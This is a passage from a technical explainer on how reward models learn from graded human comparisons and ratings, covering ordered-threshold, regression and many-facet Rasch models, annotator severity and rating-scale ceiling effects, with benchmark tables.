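| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 84.3 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 | 76.8 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 | 80.7 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
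| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

The threshold model beat the best baseline in three of six cases on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. On the pairs that RM-Bench classes as hard, it did so in only two. This standard is somewhat unfair, because the best baseline changed from case to case and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one would win. Averaged over all six cases, the threshold model scored 78.5% on RewardBench, against 76.8% for the weighted loss, the best baseline overall. On RM-Bench it scored 63.8%, against 62.8% for the margin loss. Symmetric cut points beat free ones in ten of the twelve comparisons.

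Each result comes from a single random seed, and another experiment in the paper suggests how much the scores vary. When the researchers moved some or all of the training grades by one step, RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, and it was highest when they moved every grade. If scores can differ this much without any clear pattern, an average advantage of one or two points is weak evidence.

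Each of those altered grades moved one step up or down at random, with equal probability. The paper describes them as systematic errors by annotators who over- or underestimate the strength of their preferences, but because the direction was random, the test doesn't show what happens when annotators all exaggerate. A one-step move can turn "slightly better" into a tie or a stronger preference, but never into "slightly worse", so the labels rarely lost the direction of the preference and never reversed it. Replacing grades with random ones reduced accuracy more, from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7% with half.

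On RewardBench, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors with thresholds and 433 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which is missing from the main tables. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.50 with thresholds and 3.83 without. The drop in errors is a real gain in accuracy, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on the cut points also shrinks the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the average gap by 90% without changing any ranking. A fair comparison would measure the gaps on wrongly ranked pairs relative to those on correctly ranked pairs.

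### Predicting the grade itself

An ordered-threshold model can also predict which grade an annotator will choose. Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact accuracy and 85% accuracy within one grade on the validation set of HelpSteer3. On the 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, the same method got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one grade. The sampling error on the 29.7% figure is only about two points, so the two datasets, or the ways of testing on them, must differ substantially. The HelpSteer3 figures are therefore not a reliable guide to the method's performance in general.

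The HelpSteer2 test also asked whether developers could train a reward model with another loss and add cut points afterwards.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss, cut points added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin loss, cut points added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, cut points added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Thresholds trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% |

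Joint training did much better than fitting the cut points after training the reward model, but the test put the second method at a disadvantage. The researchers fitted its cut points to the same comparisons they had used to train the reward models. Reward gaps tend to be larger on those pairs than on new ones, so the cut points may be too far out for new pairs. Two of the three baselines did worse than random guessing among seven grades, which would be right 14.3% of the time. Fitting the cut points to separate comparisons would be a better test of the method.

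### One meaning of "slightly" for everyone

The model assumes that every annotator uses the same cut points for every prompt. Suppose a reserved annotator perceives A and B as in the earlier table, but has cut points at ±1 and ±3. This person calls A "much better" 12% of the time instead of 38%, and declares a tie 38% of the time instead of 20%. If only reserved annotators judged the pair, and the model kept the cut points of ±0.5 and ±1.5 that suit everyone else, the fitted gap would be 0.52 instead of 1. If the same annotators had reported only which response seemed better, the fitted gap would have been correct, because those choices don't depend on how an annotator defines "slightly better", although they contain less information.

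Statisticians have relaxed the assumption. Cattelan describes models in which cut points vary with an annotator's characteristics, include a random term for each person, or depend on the items compared. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a generalized Rao-Kupper model whose tie thresholds come from a small number of shared factors instead of a single number. Such models need repeated judgments by the same people or of the same items. Most preference data cannot support separate cut points for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues, whose training data also came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, note that most of their prompts have only one distinct pair of responses.

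*ResponseRank* avoids shared cut points by comparing the stated strength of preferences only within one annotator's answers. An annotator's "clear" preference must rank above the same person's "slight" one, but need not rank above anyone else's. On a dataset with these two grades, this method raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Replacing the stated grades with the level of agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. The researchers attribute the small gain from stated grades partly to noise in how people report the strength of their preferences, and partly to an imbalance between the two grades, which left fewer answers to compare.

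## Ratings treated as numbers: least-squares regression

A rating attaches a number to a single response, so developers can train a reward model on ratings without modeling a choice at all. The network predicts the rating, and training minimizes the squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = (\hat r - s)^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the network's output and $s$ is the annotator's score. If an annotator gave A a 5 and the network predicts 4, the loss is 1 and training raises the prediction. The push is proportional to the error and vanishes when the prediction matches the score, so the outputs can't grow without limit as they can under the Bradley-Terry loss.

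### A reward model with five outputs

Nvidia first released HelpSteer2 as a dataset of ratings. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues added a linear layer to a trained language model to convert the model's representation of the end of the response into five numbers, one for each attribute. They trained the whole network to minimize squared error on about 10,000 prompts with two responses each.

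An output of 3.2 for helpfulness is the model's estimate of the average helpfulness rating that annotators would give the response, and it can be interpreted without comparing the response to any other. Policy training needs a single number, so the researchers took a weighted sum of the predicted ratings. For their largest model, the weights were 0.30 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. A response with predicted ratings of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, in that order, scores 5.24.

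This sum can range from −1.32 to 7.88, so it is no longer on the annotators' scale. It gives a point of correctness about two and a half times the weight of a point of helpfulness, a trade-off that no annotator was asked about. The weights came from a search for the best accuracy on RewardBench, where the model scored 92.0%, the highest result as of June 2024. Using helpfulness alone lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so accuracy probably depends little on how the weight is split between them.

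### What squared error assumes

Squared error corresponds to a particular model of noise. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, spell it out: if a score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\lambda$, the negative logarithm of its probability is

$$\frac{(s - \hat r)^2}{2\lambda^2} + \log \lambda$$

plus a constant. When $\lambda$ is the same for every response, minimizing this is the same as minimizing squared error.

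Interpreting the result as latent reward requires four assumptions. The steps between scale points must be equal, and the noise must have the same spread for every response. The scale must have no ceiling or floor that limits the ratings of good or bad responses. All annotators must use the scale in the same way for every prompt.

Least squares finds the mean rating whether or not these assumptions hold. For ratings of 5, 5 and 2, predicting the mean, 4, gives a total squared error of 6, and any other prediction gives a larger total. So the assumptions matter only for inferring latent reward from the mean rating.

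A ceiling on the rating scale by itself distorts the gaps between responses but keeps their order. Suppose annotators perceive each response's quality with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and choose a rating from 1 to 5 using cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Latent reward | Mean rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (C) | 3.00 | – |
| 1 (B) | 3.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 (A) | 4.62 | 0.69 |
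| 3 | 4.93 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 4.99 | 0.07 |

Equal increases in latent reward raise the score by smaller and smaller amounts. A policy trained on these scores would therefore gain almost nothing by improving on a response that is already somewhat better than A. A similar effect probably influences the coherence ratings in HelpSteer2, which average 3.64 out of 4.

Differences between annotators can reverse the order. If strict annotators place every cut point 1 higher, they give A a mean rating of 3.93, the same as B gets from everyone else. A model trained on strict ratings of A and ordinary ratings of B would score the two equally. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, call this strictness severity and find that it is a problem with AI judges too. They point out that collecting more data under the same conditions only narrows the error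 bars around a biased estimate.

### How a worse response gets a higher score

The order can also reverse when every annotator uses the same cut points, if the noise differs between responses. Suppose annotators' perceptions of response X are normally distributed with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.5, and their perceptions of response Y are normally distributed with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 3. X might be a plain, competent answer and Y a joke that delights some people and offends others. The cut points used above give the following ratings.

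| Rating | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 4.57 | 3.93 |

Y has the higher latent mean, but X has the higher mean rating. If annotators compared the two directly, with independent errors, they would choose Y 55% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough comparisons would rank Y above X.

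Unequal noise causes this only because the rating scale is bounded. Perceived values of 1.6 and 6 both count as a 5. Y's mean is 0.5 above the highest cut point and 3.5 above the lowest, so the ceiling cuts off much more of Y's variation than the floor does, which lowers Y's average rating. If annotators could report the exact values they perceive, the errors would cancel out and the averages would be 1.6 and 2.0.

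More ratings don't help, because X would have the higher average about 99% of the time with 30 annotators per response, and almost always with more. A developer might still reasonably prefer X, because one annotator in eight gives Y the lowest possible rating, but that choice treats the mean rating as the goal instead of as an estimate of latent reward.

### The dispute over ratings as numbers

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) demonstrated inversions of this kind, along with false alarms (finding a difference where none exists) and failures to detect real differences. They also showed that averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't solve these problems, and that there is no sure way to detect them while treating the ratings as numbers. They recommend ordered-category models, which estimate the cut points.

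Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three psychology journals and, according to *Ordinal Models*, found 68 articles that analyzed ordinal data, all of which treated the answers as numbers. Practice in human-computer interaction is more mixed. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference and found 28 uses of predictive models on ordinal answers, of which 13 were linear models and 10 were models that estimated cut points.

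The best recent evidence in defense of treating ratings as numbers concerns the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the US and UK to use sliders to show how far apart they considered the points on a life-satisfaction scale. On an index from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (the whole distance in a single step), the average was 0.17. On a five-point scale, that could mean steps of 1.3, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.7 instead of four steps of 1. Three other methods mostly gave similar or smaller values.

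Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 published estimates from wellbeing research. Re-spacing the scale could reverse the sign of about a quarter of the estimates if the new spacing was no more uneven than people's actual use of the scale, and about 60% if the spacing was arbitrary. They conclude that the signs of effects are largely robust but their relative sizes are not. If this carries over to reward models, treating ratings as numbers would usually be good enough for picking the better response, but less reliable for estimating the reward gaps that policy training uses.

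Uneven steps do not cause the inversion of X and Y, though. X has a larger share of ratings at or above every point on the scale, so any increasing set of labels gives it the higher average. A test of re-spacing would therefore classify the wrong order as perfectly robust. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, hold that comparing averages is meaningful only if one set of ratings has the larger share above every cut point. X meets this condition, so their check would also accept the wrong order. Y overtakes X only above a perceived value of 1.52, just past the highest cut point, where all values receive the top rating.

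To infer that Y is better, one has to guess from its lower ratings how far its perceived values extend above 1.5, and that guess assumes the values follow a normal curve. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) makes the same objection to ordinal models in general, because they usually assume a normal latent variable, an assumption that researchers seldom test and that is probably often false. Simulations can't show whether ordinal or continuous treatment is better either, because their designers choose which model is true. The paper is about factor analysis, where it describes both treatments as equally defensible for questions with three to six categories.

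The example with X and Y proves that an inversion can happen, but not that it happens often. How often it happens depends on how much the spread of opinion varies between responses, and one rating per response isn't enough to measure that variation.

### What ratings add

Despite these problems, ratings can show that both responses to a prompt are bad. Katoch and colleagues note that a comparison can't show this. When both ratings are low, such as 1 and 2, a developer can drop the prompt or write a better answer instead of training the policy toward the less bad response.

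Ratings also put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt don't do. A developer selecting the best responses from a whole dataset therefore has a reason to keep a response with a predicted rating of 4.5 and drop a response to another prompt with a predicted rating of 2.5. Katoch and colleagues use this property to rank language models, fitting ratings and comparisons together so that the ratings help place models with few comparisons.

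The level of a rating is useful only if a 4 means roughly the same thing for every prompt. Annotators may grade poems more generously than tax advice, or an annotator in a bad mood may have rated all the responses to one prompt. These effects shift every rating for a prompt by the same amount, and they can also make the model worse at comparing responses to the same prompt.

### Regression on scores or on differences

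Suppose the reward model's score can depend only on whether an answer cites a source, and that citing one is worth exactly 1 point. Annotators are lenient on one prompt, where they give a 5 to answers with a source and a 4 to those without. They are strict on another prompt, where the ratings are 3 and 2. Each prompt has four answers.

| Answers with a source | Mean with a source | Mean without | Estimated value of a source |
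|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on the lenient prompt, 1 on the strict | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 on the lenient prompt, 3 on the strict | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

In the first case, the regression estimate of the source's value includes some of the annotators' leniency. In the second, the annotators' strictness completely masks the source's value. More answers in the same proportions wouldn't change either estimate.

Subtracting one rating from another on the same prompt removes the disturbance. If $f$ is the part of the reward that depends on the response, $b$ the shift for the prompt and $\epsilon$ the noise, then

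$$s_A - s_B = (f_A + b + \epsilon_A) - (f_B + b + \epsilon_B) = f_A - f_B + \epsilon_A - \epsilon_B.$$

Every within-prompt difference between an answer with a source and one without is then 1, in both cases. A reward model can learn from these differences by minimizing

$$\big[(\hat r_A - \hat r_B) - (s_A - s_B)\big]^2.$$

This loss uses the size of the difference between the ratings, which Bradley-Terry trained on the winner alone ignores. Like Bradley-Terry, it leaves the reward level for each prompt undetermined, so the learned rewards can't show that both responses are bad. It also doesn't correct the inversion of X and Y, since their average difference in ratings still favors X.

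Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compared regression on scores with regression on differences. In earlier work, pairwise training had done better in mathematical reasoning and speech quality, while neither approach was consistently better on Atari games. Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for each method, given a finite set of candidate reward models. Only the bound for regression on scores includes a term for how badly the candidates fit the prompt-level shifts, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. The proof assumes that one of the candidates correctly captures the part of the reward that varies between responses.

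When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, neither method is always more accurate, because taking differences can discard information. For example, a dataset might have 100 prompts with two answers each. Both answers cite a source on 49 prompts, neither does on another 49, and only one does on the last two. If there are no prompt-level shifts and each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1, regression on scores compares the 100 answers that cite a source with the 100 that don't, and estimates the value of a source with a standard error of 0.14. Regression on differences can use only the last two prompts, so its standard error is 1.0.

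The trade-off is therefore between bias from the shifts and variance from having few informative pairs. Lee and colleagues simulated it using 200 prompts with eight responses each, and made one kind of response rare so that few pairs differed in the feature that mattered. Without prompt-level shifts, regression on scores led to better choices in every simulated problem. With larger shifts, regression on differences did better.

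Their test on language models used 1,000 prompts and up to 512 scored responses per training prompt. They trained linear reward models on a language model's internal representations and measured how far each reward model's selected response fell short of the best available. With at least 64 responses per prompt, regression on differences did significantly better for all three sources of scores. At 512 responses, it reduced the shortfall by 10%, 13% and 24%.

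These results are weaker evidence about human ratings. The scores came from three existing reward models, which don't use a five-point scale and don't vary with mood as human raters can. Two of the three belong to the Skywork-Reward family, which was trained on comparisons. That training leaves the level of the scores for each prompt arbitrary, and differencing removes this kind of shift. The experiments also used 64 responses per prompt, far more than most human datasets contain (HelpSteer2 has two).

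### Remedies that keep the regression

Developers can correct for severity by standardizing each annotator's ratings, that is, subtracting the annotator's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If a strict annotator rates A, B and C as 3, 2 and 1, and a lenient one rates them as 5, 4 and 3, their standardized ratings are identical. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the ratings of an annotator who uses the whole scale comparable to those of one who stays near the middle.

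Standardizing each annotator's ratings works only if the annotators rated similar sets of responses. If one person saw only good responses and another saw only bad ones, both would average zero after standardizing, and the real difference would disappear. Standardizing also can't restore a distinction that a lenient annotator never recorded, such as the order of two responses that both got a 5. It also requires enough ratings per person. HelpSteer2's final data contain about 64,000 ratings from roughly 1,000 annotators, or about 64 each, which would be enough to estimate a typical annotator's average to within about 0.2 points.

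Averaging ratings from several annotators reduces random error and dilutes any one person's severity. The mean of three independent ratings has a third of the variance of a single rating. Wang and colleagues collected at least three ratings per response, added two more annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. They then removed prompts where the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the data. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79. Clearer guidelines and removing unreliable annotators account for part of the increase, but keeping the ratings that agree best raises agreement automatically.

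Such a filter also changes which responses the model learns from. With three ratings each and a limit of 2 points, X would always pass, while Y would fail 45% of the time. When Y passed, its average rating would be 4.40 instead of 3.93, because the filter mostly removes sets of ratings in which someone disliked Y. The reward model's training data would then contain little evidence that Y divides people.

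A reward model can keep that information by predicting the whole distribution of ratings, with one probability for each point on the scale. For Y, it would learn that 57% of annotators give a 5 and 12% give a 1. But if a developer then reduces the distribution to its mean, Y gets 3.93 again and the inversion returns. Wu and colleagues also note that the usual loss for predicting categories ignores their order. If the true rating is 3, it treats a guess of 1 as no worse than a guess of 4. They combined this loss with squared error and learned the balance between the two during training. In six simulated control tasks, the combination usually did better than either loss alone. However, the experiment assigned ratings using fixed boundaries on the true reward, so it had no severe or inconsistent annotators.

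Replacing squared error with absolute error makes the regression predict the median instead of the mean, and weighting errors above and below the prediction differently gives other quantiles. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that re-spacing the scale can't change which of two medians is higher. For X and Y, however, both medians are 5, so the median can correct the inversion only if the scale extends high enough to separate the two responses. If the scale had a sixth point for perceived values above 1.8, the median would be 5 for X and 6 for Y, which is the right order, while the means would still be in the wrong order at 4.91 and 4.46.

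## Ratings treated as ordered categories

An ordered-threshold model uses only the order of the rating categories and estimates the distances between them from the data. For ratings, the cut points lie on the perceived value of one response instead of the perceived gap between two. With latent reward $r$, logistic noise and cut points $c_1 < c_2 < c_3 < c_4$ on a five-point scale,

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(c_k - r).$$

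Statisticians call this the proportional odds model, which McCullagh developed in 1980. Agresti (1999) described it as the most popular model for ordinal responses. The table shows the calculation for response B, whose latent reward is 1, with unevenly spaced cut points at −2, −1, 0.5 and 2.

| Rating | Perceived value | Probability of this rating or lower | Probability of this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
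| 1 | Below −2 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 2 | −2 to −1 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| 3 | −1 to 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.731 | 0.354 |
| 5 | Above 2 | 1 | 0.269 |

As with graded comparisons, training on a rating of 2, 3 or 4 moves the reward toward the middle of that rating's range (1.25 for a 4). Only a 1 or a 5 keeps moving the reward in the same direction, down for a 1 and up for a 5.

The "proportional odds" assumption is that a difference in reward multiplies the odds of a rating above each cut point by the same factor, which developers can check. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so A's odds of getting at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4 or a 5 should all be 2.72 times B's. The assumption fails when the noise differs between responses, as it did for X, the plain answer, and Y, the joke that divided annotators. An ordered-threshold model with the same noise for every response still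 ranks X above Y, because X has more ratings above every cut point. To correct the order, the model must also estimate the spread of each response's perceived values.

### What must be fixed by convention

As with comparisons, the zero and unit of the rewards are arbitrary, and changing them shifts and rescales the cut points. *Models for Ordered Outcomes* (Jackman, 2000) describes the usual conventions, which set the spread of the noise to 1 and one cut point to 0. Fixing two cut points and estimating the spread of the noise works equally well.

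Jackman gives an example in which the cut points have real units. In 1977, US senators chose between minimum wages of $2.90 and $3.15 an hour, and then between $3.05 and $3.15. If each senator votes for the option closer to their preferred wage, the cut points are the midpoints, $3.025 and $3.10. Fixing them at these values puts the latent scale in dollars, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 cents. Rating scales for responses have no such outside reference, so the unit of their latent scale is set by convention.

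Once the conventions are set, ratings identify where each reward lies relative to the cut points, and therefore how likely a response is to receive a rating of at least 4.

### Strict and lenient annotators

The simplest way to model differences between annotators is to give each one a severity $s$, which the model subtracts from the reward of everything that person rates. Suppose a strict annotator has a severity of 1 and a lenient one has −1. The strict annotator rates many responses similar to A and C, and the lenient one many similar to B and C. With the cut points above, their average ratings are as follows.

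| Response | Strict: mean | Strict: 4 or 5 | Lenient: mean | Lenient: 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.72 | 62.2% | – | – |
| B | – | – | 4.25 | 81.8% |
| C | 2.46 | 18.2% | 3.72 | 62.2% |

B has a higher raw mean than A. But both annotators rated C, and the log-odds of a rating of 4 or 5 for C are −1.5 from the strict annotator and 0.5 from the lenient one, so their severities differ by 2. The strict annotator's log-odds are 2 higher for A than for C, and the lenient annotator's are 1 higher for B than for C, so A is 1 above B, which is the true gap.

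This takes a fair amount of data. Even with known cut points and 30 ratings of C from each annotator, the estimated difference in severity has a standard error of nearly 0.5. Any error in that estimate shifts the estimated gap between A and B by the same amount.

The best-known model of this kind is the many-facet Rasch model, from Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*. It compares each rating with the one just below it:

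$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = r - \delta - s - \tau_k,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the threshold between the two ratings and $\delta$ is the difficulty of scoring well on a particular question or criterion. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model to ratings of summaries, once for human raters and once for language models. In the tradition behind the model, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains, a poor fit is a reason to examine the raters and the questions, not to make the model more flexible.

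### How much overlap the correction needs

Without C in the example, the correction would be impossible. Rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, with severities of 1 and −1, predict the same ratings as rewards of 1 and 2 with no difference in severity. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) states the general requirement that shared elements must link all the annotators and responses into one network. The links can be indirect, so two annotators with no response in common can be compared through a third who shares a response with each.

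Linacre describes an essay test in which 12 judges rated three essays by each of 32 people, for 1,152 ratings. A simulated plan with 96 ratings, one per essay, still placed all the examinees and judges on one scale, though with low precision. This works because the model assigns each examinee a single ability across all three essays. A reward model has to score individual responses, so developers could use such a plan only if they assumed that all responses from one policy are equally good.

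When most responses get a single rating, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters also score one common set. Random assignment is another option. *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps, suggests treating randomly assigned groups as equal on average and attributing any difference in their average ratings to rater severity. A reward model also links raters to some extent because it generalizes, giving similar scores to similar responses rated by different people.

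### Separate cut points for each annotator

A severity shift can't describe an annotator who avoids the ends of the scale. An annotator with cut points at −4, −2, 1 and 4 would give B a 1 less than 1% of the time and a 5 about 5% of the time, compared with 27% in the first table. Describing this habit takes four numbers per annotator instead of one.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fitted such a model to OpenAI's data on news summaries. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on seven-point scales. After the adjustment for rater effects, two language models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above the human-written summaries and above models with higher raw averages.

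The paper attributes the new order to differences between raters, but differences in severity are unlikely to explain it. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their analysis a proof of concept, also fitted a separate model to each source because they couldn't estimate a joint one. The 19 sets of estimates therefore may not share a zero point, which makes it risky to use them to compare sources.

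### Classification, thresholds and regression

Classification, ordered thresholds and regression differ in what they take from the labels, as relabeling the scale shows.

| Method | What it predicts for a response | If 2 and 4 trade places | If 1 to 5 become 1, 2, 7, 16, 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Five separate probabilities | Same fit | Same fit |
| Ordered thresholds | One reward, with shared cut points | Different fit | Same fit |
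| Regression | One average rating | Different fit | Different fit |

A classifier ignores the order of the ratings, an ordered-threshold model uses their order but not their numerical values, and regression treats the gaps between the numbers as real distances. But developers usually turn a classifier's output into a reward by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and this average also treats the gaps as real distances.

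### Rating-based reinforcement learning

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on ratings of short video segments. Their reward model scores each moment of a segment, and the scores add up to the segment's return. They rescale the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

They then choose class boundaries that reproduce the proportions of the labels. If a person called 20 of 100 segments "bad", the boundary lies halfway between the 20th and 21st lowest returns. The probability of class $i$, with boundaries $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, is proportional to

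$$e^{-k(R - b_i)(R - b_{i+1})},$$

where $R$ is the rescaled return and $k$ represents the annotator's consistency. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen class.

Wu and colleagues criticize this loss for ignoring the order of the classes, but the formula does use it. Dividing the expressions for neighboring classes gives

$$\log \frac{P(i)}{P(i-1)} = k\,(b_{i+1} - b_{i-1})(R - b_i),$$

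which has the same form as the many-facet Rasch model, except that wider classes have a steeper slope. Take five equally wide classes and $k = 30$. If the annotator chose the third class, the loss is 1.7 when the return is in the middle of the fourth and 5.1 when it is in the middle of the fifth.

The boundaries make the training signal depend on the batch. White and colleagues describe the rescaling for the whole set of rated segments, while *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) describes it for each training batch. Suppose a batch has returns of 2, 1 and 0, with the first two rated good and the last bad. The segment with a return of 1 is rescaled to 0.5, the boundary is at 0.25, and with $k = 10$ the predicted probability of "good" is 0.92. In a batch with returns of 3, 2 and 1, all rated good, the same segment is rescaled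 to 0, the boundary is also at 0, and the probability is 0.5.

The trained reward model gives a segment the same reward whatever else is in the batch. But the rescaling during training removes any shift shared by a whole batch, so ratings lose much of their advantage over comparisons. For example, the model can't learn from a batch of uniformly good segments that they are good. Large, well-mixed batches reduce the problem. If each batch came from one annotator, the rescaling would correct for that annotator's severity, with the same drawback as standardizing each annotator's ratings.

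Rose and colleagues recommend setting $k$ near 1, which gave the best policies in most of their tests. With two classes and $k = 1$, the model never gives "good" a probability above 0.73, even for the best segment. The simulated annotators in these tests made no errors, so this value works for training but doesn't describe how reliably they rated segments.

### Tests with simulated and human ratings

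White and colleagues first compared their method with learning from pairwise choices, using simulated ratings with evenly spaced boundaries between classes. On a walking robot, results improved with more classes, and five or six classes beat pairwise choices. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat pairwise choices, but more classes made the results worse. When one of the researchers rated a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, with three runs for each number of classes.

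Twenty people with no experience of these tasks then spent 30 minutes on each method. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 pairwise choices. On the two tasks with a measurable reward, ratings led to similar or better policies. But everyone used just two classes, "good" and "bad", so the study tested quick absolute judgments rather than the ordering of several categories. White and colleagues also found that ratings did consistently better among the top three participants, but this is weaker evidence because those participants were selected by their results.

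The later version by Wu and colleagues adds squared error to this loss. Its regression target is the logarithm of 1 plus a multiple of the rating, so the gaps between targets shrink toward the top of the scale. The developers choose this spacing, whereas an ordered-threshold model would estimate it.

### A distribution over ratings learned from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces the ordinal probabilistic reward model, which gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. These are the probabilities that a language model, given the response, assigns to the nine digits as its next word. The training data are mainly comparisons, not ratings. The model treats the scores of the two compared responses as independent draws, and training raises the probability that the chosen response draws the higher score.

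For example, the chosen response might score 8 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, while the rejected one scores 7 or 5 with equal probability. The chosen response then scores higher with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The final reward is the average score, which is 7.2 for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one, so this method also treats the differences between scores as meaningful.

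Comparisons alone don't give scores an absolute meaning. A model that scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1 fits the comparison as well as one that scores them 9 and 8. One method therefore labels some responses as bad, normal or good, and assigns these labels to scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Its first version rewarded the model only for putting each response in its region. When the two responses had different labels, this gave no incentive to move their scores further apart within the regions. The final version, called region flooding tuning, restores that incentive by also counting some score combinations outside the regions.

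The paper reports improvements of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, which match percentage-point differences in average accuracy across four benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 74.2%, against 71.3% for GPT-4o and 66.8% for a Skywork reward model, the highest and lowest scores among the public models listed. Those models differ in size and training data as well as in method. With the same language model, switching from the Bradley-Terry loss to the new one raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

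In a role-playing test, the new loss without quality labels scored 64.3%, and Bradley-Terry with a margin scored 64.2%. Adding general training data raised these to 68.1% and 67.9%. Quality labels added another 1.1 and 2.1 points. On the four general benchmarks, where an AI system had produced most of the labels, quality labels changed the average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. They did make the scores more meaningful, reducing the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the three quality levels from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The method's main benefit is therefore an interpretable scale, which comes mostly from the quality labels.

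### When the cut points move

All these methods assume that a rating means the same thing for every prompt, but annotators may apply different standards to different prompts. Katoch and colleagues include a difficulty for each prompt, which they can estimate because the same language models answer many prompts. In reward learning, each response belongs to only one prompt, so raising a prompt's difficulty and all its rewards by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. If each prompt has its own unconstrained difficulty, the ratings therefore provide no information about how responses to different prompts compare.

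Annotators' standards can also change over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, annotators marked sentences as annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the sentences from recent papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch. In a logistic model, this change is equivalent to moving a cut point by 0.63. Because the sentences were in random order, the drift did not bias comparisons between groups of sentences. But if annotators rated an old policy's responses on the first day and a new policy's on the second, the same drift would look like a change in quality.

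A rating can also depend on the previous item. While re-rating texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) accounts for this by making each rater's severity depend on the quality of the item just before. If severity rises by 0.3 for each unit of the previous response's reward, B gets a 4 or 5 from 62% of annotators who have just seen C, but from only 48% of those who have just seen A. The model also allows a rater's ability to tell good from bad to change smoothly over a session, through practice or fatigue. Fitting it requires a record of the order in which each person rated the responses.

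## Ratings and comparisons tested on the same responses

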